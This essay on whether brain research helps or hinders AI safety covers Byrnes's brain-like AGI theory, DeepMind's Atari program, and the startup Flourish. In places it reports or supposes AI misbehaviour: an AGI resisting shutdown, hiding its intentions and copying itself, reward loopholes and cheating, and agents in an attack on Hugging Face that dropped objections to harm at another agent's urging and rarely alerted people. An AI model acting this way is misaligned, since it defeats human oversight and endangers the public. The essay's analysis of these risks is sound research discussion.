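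Publishing the data makes spillover harder to control. The roadmap proposes releasing brain recordings in formats that machine-learning researchers can use easily, so that safety researchers will work with them, but anyone else could download them too. However, large AI companies have shown limited interest in brain data so far. The recordings would also help people study epilepsy, paralysis and psychiatric illness whatever happens in AI. A funder who thinks AGI is far off, or that brain research will hardly affect when it arrives, can support much of the roadmap for its medical benefits alone.

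### If AGI is three years away

After the roadmap, Amaranth issued a request for information on what neuroscience can do if AGI arrives within about three years using today's methods. Most of the roadmap doesn't fit that assumption. It suggests projects for a coordinated seven-year effort, including better recording devices, realistic virtual animals and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons. Some might be finished sooner with enough money, but engineers would still have to turn the results into something that makes a language model safer.

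In the roadmap's trends, the capacity to record neurons grows much more slowly than the computing used in AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. In three years, it would grow by about half with electrodes and nearly quadruple with imaging. The roadmap estimates that the computing used in AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, which would increase it by a factor of 12 to 64 over the same period. It also estimates that enough funding could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, but that would still give less than a threefold increase in three years. AI tools can speed up the analysis and the tracing of neurons, but recording an hour of an animal's brain activity still takes an hour.

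A three-year plan would therefore have to rely on existing data and models. Researchers could repeat the failed experiment on moral decisions with larger fMRI datasets from other laboratories, and drop the idea if it failed again. They could also run online tests to measure which altered images fool people, which the roadmap lists as a gap and which requires no animals. Above all, they could apply their methods to the language models that companies are deploying now. If AGI comes from such models, better ways to detect deception would be useful immediately, unlike an accurate twin of a macaque's V4.

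This suits the postdoc from the earlier examples better than a move into large-scale brain mapping. If he already decodes neural activity, he could learn the standard interpretability tools in months and test them on a model whose weights anyone can download. The head of the cortex laboratory could give the same project to two of her eight researchers without leaving her students or returning her grant. She should choose the question carefully, because studying how a language model recognises that it is being tested would help safety more clearly than studying how it learns from so few examples in a prompt.

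## Steven Byrnes's research on how the brain sets its own goals

Steven Byrnes's plan for using the brain's innate drives is based on a theory of where human goals come from. The Amaranth roadmap describes the plan but doesn't evaluate it. Byrnes is a physicist who works for the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he took up AGI safety as a hobby in 2018 or 2019, wondered what would happen if AGI worked like a brain, and taught himself neuroscience. A grant let him do this full time from about 2021.

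Byrnes doesn't want anyone to build brain-like AGI. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety without liking earthquakes. By brain-like AGI he means a system with the same algorithmic ingredients that make people intelligent, whether engineers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. He thinks it much more likely than not that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to apply. He roughly guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but admits it could come earlier or later than that.

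### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus (which helps form memories), the cerebellum and the striatum (a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions). At birth, this subsystem produces almost nothing useful, like an artificial neural network whose connections still have random strengths. With experience, it builds a model of the world, which it uses to plan.

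The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. Genes set most of its rules. It controls innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals that act as rewards and penalties. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, an AI method in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and favours those that lead to more reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward.

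Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch is stronger than the familiar claim that the brain is plastic. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he compares plasticity to a variable in a computer program. The instruction a = a + 1 changes a stored number every time it runs, but it is not a learning algorithm. The hypothalamus can therefore change with experience and still follow mostly innate rules.

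Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the Amaranth roadmap, explains in an essay for Asterisk magazine why the reward function has to be elaborate. An animal can't learn to survive from a reward for surviving, because failure would kill it before it could learn. Evolution instead attached rewards to things that help an animal survive, such as warmth, food, play and exploration. Different rewards lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and people to learn to deceive one another, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure. The steering subsystem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

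### How an instinct attaches to an idea

Marblestone describes making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The unpleasant feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist. Genes can't specify which cortical neurons will represent "admired scientist", because the cortex has to learn that concept. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty of connecting symbols to things in the world the symbol grounding problem.

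Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one particular signal from the steering subsystem. They belong to the learning subsystem and are probably mostly in and around the striatum. One of his most developed examples is laughter, which many biologists think evolved to show that a fight is only play. According to Byrnes, a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no reason to expect serious harm.

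Suppose a father plays peekaboo with his baby daughter. His disappearance is slightly alarming, his return is reassuring, and she laughs without having to learn how. Meanwhile, a Thought Assessor receives input from many cortical neurons and tries to predict the laughter signal. In a standard textbook rule for this kind of learning, each connection changes by:

learning rate × (signal − prediction) × activity of the input

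In an illustrative example, the learning rate is 0.2, the signal is 1 when she laughs, and a group of neurons has an activity of 1 during the game. If the connection starts at 0 and no other input contributes, it rises to 0.2 after the first game, 0.36 after the second and about 0.89 after the tenth. Neurons that are just as active when she isn't laughing don't help the prediction, so they end up with little influence.

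The Thought Assessor sends its prediction back to the steering subsystem, which can then respond to the learned pattern as well as to the original cues. By adulthood the pattern may be a friend's deadpan voice or an absurd turn in a story. The steering subsystem receives only a prediction that the situation calls for laughter, and still has no concept of a joke. Shame would develop in the same way from a different innate signal. Byrnes proposes that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict reactions such as crying, goosebumps or fleeing.

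A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which Marblestone cites, shows how learning might start from such simple cues. The model had an innate detector for one object setting another in motion, and because hands often do this, it could learn to recognise them. With a face detector as well, it could learn to work out where people were looking, based on the assumption that people tend to look at hands. The model supports the idea that simple innate signals can train complex concepts, but it concerns perception, so it doesn't show how a concept comes to matter to someone.

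### Evidence from cells and circuits

If Byrnes is right, evolution should have put much of its specialised machinery into the steering subsystem, because the learning subsystem mostly needs a general-purpose structure. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits this prediction. But the hypothalamus also regulates thirst, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for that even if Byrnes is wrong. A cortex with fewer cell types could also still have detailed innate wiring, so the study is better evidence for a complex steering subsystem than for a cortex that starts without content.

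Experiments on particular circuits show more directly that the hypothalamus produces social motives. Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animal rejoins others. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found a different circuit that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Byrnes notes that researchers have found cell groups for parenting as successfully as for aggression, and he expects the same in people.

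The human evidence is thinner. On *Brain Inspired*, a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the theoretical neuroscientist Ann Kennedy described a woman who feels no pain because of a mutation and who says she has never been angry or afraid. Kennedy suggested that the mutation might stop her hypothalamus from sustaining the activity behind anger and fear. That would fit Byrnes's theory, but it is a tentative explanation of one case.

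Songbirds and flies provide evidence that brains use more than one simple reward. Singing to a mate suppresses the dopamine error signals that help a songbird copy its tutor, so the reward depends on the social situation as well as the sound. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the region where the fly learns associations. Marblestone takes this as a hint that brains train many separate assessors. But neither finding shows that a person's sense of justice develops from innate signals in this way.

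Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects support from Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George, and connectionists such as Randall O'Reilly, who explain thinking through networks that learn. He expects opposition from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has many evolved modules. Others describe the cortex as a network pretrained by evolution. If they are right, a machine with a blank cortex and a perfect copy of the hypothalamus's rewards might still not develop human motives, because it would lack some of what produces them.

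Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes replies that engineers can simulate hormones or a body if they are necessary. Marblestone's caution is harder to answer. He finds the theory promising but says neither its biology nor its algorithms are fully worked out. He thinks testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects, new research groups and more than a few years. Marblestone has an interest in such projects because he leads Convergent Research, which launched the brain-mapping non-profit E11 Bio, but he could still be right about what the test requires.

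### The missing reward function

A brain-like AGI would have what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers could put anything they liked. He argues that kindness wouldn't appear by itself. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, would play random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He also appeals to the philosopher David Hume's principle that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. A cortex trained only to predict what it senses would learn how people suffer without wanting to help them.

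Programmers can't simply write "be kind" as the reward, because the program has to calculate the reward from something it can detect. If it rewards smiles that a camera picks up, a photograph of a smile will earn the same reward. Byrnes sees no principled difference between a clever solution the programmers didn't think of and a loophole in how they defined success, so a system that searches hard for clever solutions will also find loopholes.

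Today's reinforcement-learning researchers deal with this by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for years and then fail. As in Russell's argument, an AGI that plans well enough will try not to be switched off, and it might hide its intentions while it copies itself to other computers. How suddenly this would happen matters a great deal, because researchers may get a useful warning if systems try to deceive people while they are still bad at it.

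Byrnes doubts that interpretability would solve the problem, though it could be part of a plan. An AGI's model of the world would contain millions of learned concepts and would keep changing. Developers who repeatedly stopped the system to inspect it would fall behind competitors who didn't. A good training environment wouldn't be enough either, because the AGI would keep learning after it left. He compares this to children who leave their parents for a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

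Programmers could try to build an AGI that has no preferences about the distant future and so has little reason to resist being switched off. Byrnes thinks such a system would get so little done that some other company would build a more ambitious one. But people care about both outcomes and how they behave, and their societies have developed science and the global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture of preferences, although nobody knows how to produce that mixture.

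### Why language models may not remove the problem

Language models often follow instructions sensibly, which Byrnes attributes to their getting most of their ability by imitating what people have written. Imitation gives them ordinary human judgement, but he thinks it also stops them from going far beyond human knowledge. His test is whether an AI could found a company and, over several years, build its revenue to a billion dollars a year without any human help. He expects that an AI able to do this would have to learn from its own experience, and that a trick based on imitation wouldn't keep it safe. He therefore doesn't take the sensible behaviour of language models as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

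Many AI researchers disagree. They think a large enough language model may have the knowledge and internal sophistication to do without continual learning or an explicit model of the world. Marblestone accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on extremely hard problems is some evidence for their view, although it doesn't show that the model could run a company unaided for years.

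The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to distinguish, since companies now train language models to act as agents partly through reinforcement learning. Bengio hypothesizes that some of the recent incidents came from rewards that a model could earn by cheating. If so, reward design matters for current systems too, even if the brain turns out to be a poor guide to it.

Anthony Zador's *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) starts with the July attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but dropped the objection when another agent urged it to continue. A few agents left the attack, and almost none tried to alert a person. In Zador's terms, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. He considers the helpfulness that language models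 learn in their final round of training superficial and easily removed. In the brain, by contrast, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger system for thinking.

His example supports the claim that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee obedience. It is weaker evidence that an innate drive would guarantee it. A starving person may steal food while knowing it is wrong, but people also fast for religious reasons and go on hunger strike, so even hunger doesn't always determine what people do. A drive that resisted every form of persuasion would also be harder to correct if its designers had made a mistake. Zador and Marblestone both worked on the roadmap, so they aren't wholly independent, but they reached the idea in different ways. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training goals, while Zador argued in a 2019 paper that much animal behaviour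 is innate. It is therefore possible to accept Byrnes's emphasis on innate drives without accepting that the cortex starts blank.

### What Byrnes wants researchers to do

Byrnes rates eight research problems by how enthusiastic he is about them. In January 2026 he added reward function design to the list.

| Problem | Stars out of five | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 | The rewards behind moral feelings matter most for safety, and few people study them |
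| Check his claims about the brain | 3 | If they are wrong, the work he has based on them should go too |
| Design reward functions | 4 | The field has mostly studied how to maximise a reward, not which reward to choose |
| Handle unusual cases of learned concepts | 5 | An AGI may want to be "helpful" in cases where the word has no clear meaning |
| Prove something about what an AGI's concepts mean | 5 | It may be impossible, but success could reveal the system's goals |
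| Build a huge world model that people can read | 3 | It could help them interpret an AGI, but programmers might not use it |
| Build a secure, easy-to-use test environment | 3 | An immature AGI could learn there without escaping, but he knows little about the subject |
| Combine the parts into a complete plan | 5 | Many of the design choices depend on one another |

In explaining why social instincts deserve five stars, Byrnes distinguishes between how the brain learns from rewards and what its reward function is. He estimates that neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on the first question and almost none that directly address the second. They can study learning without knowing the whole reward function because a piece of cheese and an electric shock are enough reward and punishment for an experiment.

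To find the reward function, researchers would identify the circuits behind social reactions, work out what makes each one respond, and trace how those responses lead to adult moral feelings. Byrnes suggests starting with theory and existing data, then running new experiments, for instance on the wiring of one part of the hypothalamus. Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. One such comparison would be between prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and meadow voles, which mostly don't.

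Byrnes has sketched two human drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. He connects sympathy reward with compassion but also with dehumanisation, and approval reward with both obeying social norms and seeking status. A developer who copied all human social instincts would therefore copy some dangerous ones. Learning how each instinct works might let developers choose among them, but nobody yet knows whether they can be separated.

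Byrnes's advice is discouraging for a laboratory head who hopes to do this work on an existing grant. He once looked for projects that would both impress conventional funders and help AGI safety, and he thinks his spare-time blogging was far more useful than the best compromise he could find. His experience may not apply to someone who already studies parental care in mice, because that research is close to what he recommends. He puts funding specifically for AGI safety at about $150 million a year, of which technical work unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1%, or less than $1.5 million.

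### Whether steering research is safer

Byrnes hopes that the details of how the cortex learns will be the last thing anyone discovers about the brain. He thinks knowing them would help enormously in building AGI and only slightly in making it safe. In his view, safety depends most on what a system learns to pursue and how its training signals are calculated. A neuroscientist who accepts this would rather study the hypothalamus and brainstem than cortical learning.

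Marblestone's account of AI gives a reason to doubt this distinction. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected the right training signals. If so, research on the steering subsystem could supply one of the most valuable missing ingredients for AI capability. He describes innate rewards as part of how animals acquire useful skills within a single lifetime, an ability AI companies want their systems to have.

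Byrnes counts curiosity rewards among the few interesting ideas that reward designers already have, and these rewards also make agents more capable. In 2018, OpenAI researchers gave an agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are too rare for ordinary trial and error to work well. The agent beat the average human score.

It would therefore be better to judge a steering project by the signal it studies. A reward for exploration, or one that directs an infant's attention to speech, would mostly help a machine learn. The signals behind sympathy or guilt would help it much less with programming or mathematics, but they could still help a company sell a more appealing product or a manipulator understand what makes people trust a machine. One experiment may also reveal both kinds of signal, since young animals practise skills and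 form bonds while playing.

The boundary is also unclear on the cortical side. Thought Assessors are part of the learning subsystem, so explaining how shame attaches to a new idea requires some knowledge of how that subsystem learns. Proving something about what an AGI's concepts mean, a project Byrnes gives five stars, probably requires this too. His distinction is still useful for the computational neuroscientist studying how the cortex predicts what it will sense. Her project is about the learning process, and knowing which instincts matter for safety wouldn't make its results less useful to an AI developer.

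Steering research also has medical value. Marblestone suggests that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may involve faults in the brain's internal teaching. Unlike most of the safety benefit, this benefit doesn't depend on AGI being brain-like. With the middle inputs used earlier, a year of AI safety work by someone with a fit of 1 saves about 350 expected lives. If steering research matters for safety only when AGI is brain-like, and the neuroscientist puts the chance of brain-like AGI at 30%, the figure falls to about 105. The shortage of researchers in the area raises the estimate again, because early work usually achieves more. Marblestone adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

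### Who would use the findings

A LessWrong contributor who wanted more neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in AI safety also worried that brain research might do more harm than good. If AGI may resemble the brain, studying the brain could show safety researchers what to prepare for, but far more people could use the same knowledge to make AI more capable. The contributor was very unsure of this argument and asked readers for help with it.

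If 20 capability researchers could use a finding for every safety researcher who could, it would reduce the risk only if each safety researcher lowered the risk by more than 20 times as much as each capability researcher raised it. A practical learning rule for the cortex would probably increase the risk. An account of sympathy might reduce it, because most capability researchers would have no use for such an account, and the ratio of capability to safety researchers using it might be closer to one to one.

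The writer also asked whether any intelligent system would need a given brain property or whether designers would have to add it on purpose. Developers will probably arrive at a necessary property anyway, so studying it in the brain could warn safety researchers what to expect, though it might also help developers get there sooner. Social instincts seem more likely to be optional. If so, developers could build AGI without them, and research on them would help only if someone chose to use it.

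One commenter replied that if AGI is likely to resemble the brain, safety researchers should study brain-like AGI before mainstream AI researchers recognise that likelihood. This is persuasive if safety researchers can learn what to expect without first solving the engineering problems. The commenter also thought that a discovery could reach the safety community without speeding up everyone else, though more easily for theoretical than practical work. That depends on people keeping the discovery quiet, which may be difficult for a neuroscientist who needs publications to get her next job.

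The same commenter suggested that a researcher who found a useful architecture could stop explaining its advantages and study how to make such systems safe. The researcher might publish a method for testing whether a learned reward leads to deception without describing the learning algorithm that suggested the test. But a safety method often reveals something about the system it is for, so the researcher would still have to consider whether a competent engineer could work out the rest.

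## How far brain research speeds up AI: DeepMind's replay and Flourish

Avoiding a line of brain research lowers the risk from AI only if engineers would have used its findings and would have made slower progress without them. People who think brain research has contributed a lot to AI often cite a program that learned to play Atari video games. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, described it in a 2013 paper and then in *Nature* in 2015.

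### How the Atari program learned

The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, and nobody told it the rules. For each possible move, a neural network predicted how many points the program would go on to earn. DeepMind trained the network by temporal-difference learning, in which a system uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. After each move it calculated:

error = reward + γ × next prediction − old prediction

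Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the program predicts that a move will bring 4 points. The move earns 1 point at once, and the best next move has a predicted value of 5. If γ is 0.9, the improved estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the error is 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old prediction rises from 4 to 4.15. The program can therefore learn from a move long before the game ends.

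Neural networks often learn badly this way because each moment of a game closely resembles the one before. If the ball stays on the left of the screen for a while, the network learns mostly about the left and may lose what it had learned about the right. DeepMind dealt with this by using experience replay. The program stored its last million experiences, each with a situation, a move, a reward and the situation that followed. It then trained on random batches of 32 from the whole store.

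Replay made a large difference. In the game Breakout, the program scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it. The full program reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

### Which ideas came from the brain

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. To explain this, McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed a year later that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so doesn't overwrite what it has already learned. DeepMind's 2015 paper cited this theory and called experience replay "biologically inspired".

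However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published experience replay in 1992, two years before the rat recordings. He proposed it because an agent that learns from each experience once and then discards it wastes data. DeepMind's 2013 paper credits Lin with the method and doesn't mention the hippocampus.

Neuroscience may have helped in a less direct way. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind and a co-author of the 2015 paper, had written his doctorate on memory and the hippocampus. Knowing that brains replay experiences could have made a twenty-year-old method seem worth retrying. In 2017 he and three colleagues wrote that theories about the brain's memory systems had directly inspired replay. Even if they were right, the time saved was probably short, because Lin's method was already public. In 2016 another DeepMind team got better results without replay. They ran many copies of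 a game at once, which also gave the network varied situations.

Temporal-difference learning owes even less to brain recordings. Arthur Samuel used a similar idea in a checkers program in 1959, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the early 1980s, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead, and went quiet if the juice failed to come. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the prediction error in Sutton's method, so an idea from computer science explained the recordings.

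Sutton and Barto did borrow from psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. Their model explained why a rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light presented with it. Such experiments look further from AI than almost anything a systems neuroscientist does today, so a researcher in 1972 who wanted to avoid helping AI probably wouldn't have thought to avoid them.

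### Convolutional networks and attention

The convolutional network is a better example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel described "simple" cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex" cells, which respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980, 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel's main paper on the cat's cortex, Kunihiko Fukushima built a program with alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. Networks of this type took over image recognition only after 2012, once researchers had fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled photographs.

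The visual cortex gave engineers a useful design, but fifty years passed before it mattered much. Engineers might eventually have managed without it. Since 2020, researchers have shown that transformers, which have much less of this structure built in, can match convolutional networks if they train on enough images.

Attention, the central operation of the transformer, owes little to neuroscience despite its name. To interpret a word, the network scores how relevant each of the other words is, then averages information from them, weighted by those scores. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced an early version for translation in 2014. Bahdanau later recalled that he got the idea from translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the name. Unlike human attention, which picks out a few things and neglects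 the rest, a transformer does its calculation for every word in parallel.

### What citations show and miss

A few famous cases may be unrepresentative. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra looked for a broader pattern by tracing how often papers in one field cite papers in the other. He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow and dominated by tools. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts.

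The Atari program fits this description, because the memory theory that DeepMind cited in 2015 was already twenty years old. If the pattern holds, a typical new finding about the brain will take a long time to reach AI developers, if it ever does. The ideas they use most are already in textbooks, so nobody can withdraw them.

Two commentaries on Duarte's analysis, both in The Transmitter, give neuroscience more credit. One suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, a less quantitative method that could reveal influence missing from the citations. For example, a citation count would show no link between the 2013 Atari paper and the hippocampus, although Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for years before co-founding DeepMind, which produced the paper. The head of the cortex laboratory might similarly influence AI more through her students than through her papers. Any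 who join an AI company would bring years of training in how brains learn, including whatever she decided not to publish.

The other commentary points out that the absolute number of AI papers drawing on neuroscience is rising. If the AI literature grows tenfold while the share of such papers halves, there will be five times as many of them, and a single one can change the field.

This commentary also argues that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. That is weaker evidence, since engineers can arrive at the same design independently, as they did with the dopamine signal. The parallels may also be shallower than they look. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) describes a test of this for vision by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal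 cortex of two macaques while the animals told apart ten kinds of object in 1,320 images. Artificial networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well, but the neurons' responses failed to predict much of the activity inside the networks. Each monkey's neurons predicted the other's well, so the method probably doesn't explain this failure.

Larger networks, and those optimised for a single task, predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from neurons. The networks seem to solve part of the problem in ways the brain doesn't. If so, their success owes less to the brain than the usual comparisons suggest, and the brain may use methods that engineers haven't yet found.

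Neither citations nor careers show how much earlier AI advanced because of neuroscience. A citation analysis would count DeepMind's reference to the hippocampus as influence, but DeepMind made that reference only in the second paper about a program that already worked.

### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

Murray argues that engineers usually solve the hard problems first and neuroscientists then build on their progress. He regards the word "neural" in AI as a leftover from the 1940s and 1950s. Temporal-difference learning and transformers both support his view. Duarte likewise writes that recent AI achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience in how they work. But he adds that the brain is still the only known system with fully general intelligence, and machines have yet to match its efficiency and flexibility.

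*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) called for investment in basic neuroAI research to speed up AI. Its 27 authors included LeCun, Marblestone, Jeff Hawkins and Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophe. Neuroscientists who ask for money on these grounds can't easily claim later that their work doesn't affect when AGI arrives. In an episode of *Brain Inspired* (The Transmitter, 2024), Zador said he thinks evolution and development could show how AI can learn from less data, and that the brief electrical spikes neurons use to communicate could save energy.

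The National Academies' workshop summary, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), records a more cautious position. Several speakers, including McClelland, Sejnowski and the machine-learning researcher Ankit Patel, said that the algorithms behind today's most powerful AI both resemble the brain and differ from it, and that each field can learn from the comparison. Patel also recommended simple models of how networks learn, which could explain both brains and machines. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is more optimistic about how much neuroscience can still improve AI.

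David Sussillo has worked in both AI and neuroscience, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. The caption to his interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. On that view, the case for avoiding brain research is strongest if current methods fall short, leaving AGI decades away.

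### Flourish

In June 2026 a New York start-up called Flourish announced that it would look for the brain's "core algorithm" and build AI from it. According to Deutscher (2026), *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, which cites WIRED for many of its facts, the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and the rest from investors including Lux Capital, GV (an investment arm of Google's parent company) and the healthcare fund Catalio.

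Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon helped create Internet Explorer and later co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology is behind a Meta wristband that lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. He is also a venture partner at Lux Capital, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), so Lux's investment is a less independent endorsement than it might seem.

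Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to study cortical columns, vertical groups of neurons that run through the layers of the cortex. The hope is that evolution built the human cortex by repeating one circuit many times, so that understanding a single column would explain much of the whole. Experiments on newborn ferrets give this some support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. This suggests that different areas learn in similar ways.

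But columns may not be the right thing to study. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the column "a structure without a function". They noted, for example, that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye and others barely have them, with no known difference in how well they see. Microscope images of dead tissue can show which neurons connect and how big their synapses are. But a learning rule describes how those synapses change, so Flourish will also need recordings from living animals.

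The US government has already tried something similar. In 2016 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began a project of about $100 million called MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which aimed to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering a cubic millimetre of cortex. By 2025 the researchers had published a map of about 200,000 cells from a mouse's visual cortex and the activity of about 75,000 neurons. Neuroscientists now use the map widely, but it has not led to a learning algorithm that AI companies depend on. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project also bases its AI on cortical columns, and it publishes its code. Flourish has more money than either project and better tools for tracing neurons, and it can turn its findings into products itself.

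Flourish's best-publicised goal is to save energy. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, which needs about 20 watts. It wants to cut the card's figure by more than a factor of ten, and i-SCOOP reports a target of 20 to 50 watts. The comparison with the brain is somewhat misleading because one card can answer many people at once. If a card draws 600 watts and serves 50 users at the same time, it uses 12 watts per user.

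РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* also reports a claim that the fruit fly's neural network is ten times as efficient as a transformer. The ratio means little unless we know the task and what the researchers measured. Even if the claim is correct, it wouldn't show that a similar network could write software.

Flourish had no product, benchmark result or finished model when it raised the money, according to i-SCOOP. Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years, while РБК-Україна gives seven to ten years for a full counterpart to the human brain. The investment shows that wealthy people think the search might succeed, but they may not think it likely, because investors can profit from a bet they expect to fail nine times out of ten.

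### Continual learning

Flourish's near-term plan may matter more for AI risk than the energy savings. Deutscher reports that the company wants to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices and is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it. РБК-Україна adds that Flourish is designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, so that a model could learn while people use it.

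Most language models stop learning when their training ends. They can use the text they are given, including notes from earlier conversations, but the strengths of their connections stay fixed. If engineers keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens much less in people, who can learn Spanish at forty without forgetting how to drive.

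This is a likely place for brain research to speed up AI, because the brain has a solution that engineers want and don't yet have. It is also part of what Byrnes thinks today's language models lack. Experience replay was one partial remedy, since it mixed old situations with new ones. Another came from DeepMind in 2017. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of experiments in which mice learned a skill and some of their synapses grew larger, then stayed that way while the animals learned other things. The researchers gave a network a similar way of protecting important connections by training it to minimise:

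loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current strength of connection i, and θᵢ* is its strength after learning the old task. Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that connection, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Suppose λ is 2 and two connections each change by 0.1. If F is 100 for the first connection and 1 for the second, the first change adds 1 to the loss and the second adds 0.01. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing connections that matter little to the old one.

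The method let a single network learn ten Atari games in turn, though it played them less well than ten separate networks. It did not solve the general problem, and companies still mostly retrain their models or give them better notes. The episode is nevertheless a reason not to rely too much on Duarte's finding about classical concepts. The main mouse experiments dated from 2009 to 2015, so the idea took two to eight years to reach an AI program.

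A good solution would make AI more useful and also harder to keep safe. Tests before release show a company only how the model behaves at that point. If a million copies then learn from different owners, they will come to differ from the model that passed the tests and from one another. Some might pick up bad habits that their users reward, and the company would have trouble finding those copies, particularly if they ran on phones without contacting its servers.

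### A job at Flourish

Suppose Flourish offers the postdoc a job turning recordings from the cortex into learning algorithms. He can make a rough estimate of the harm. Say the company has a 5% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year, and he would be one of 50 equally important researchers for five years. His share of the expected acceleration is a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If a year's acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills 8 billion people, those nine hours add 8,000 expected deaths, or 1,600 for each year he works there. But Flourish could hire someone else, and if the next candidate is four-fifths as good, his taking the job adds only 320 expected deaths a year. Under the middle inputs used earlier, a safety researcher with a fit of 1 saves about 350 expected lives a year.

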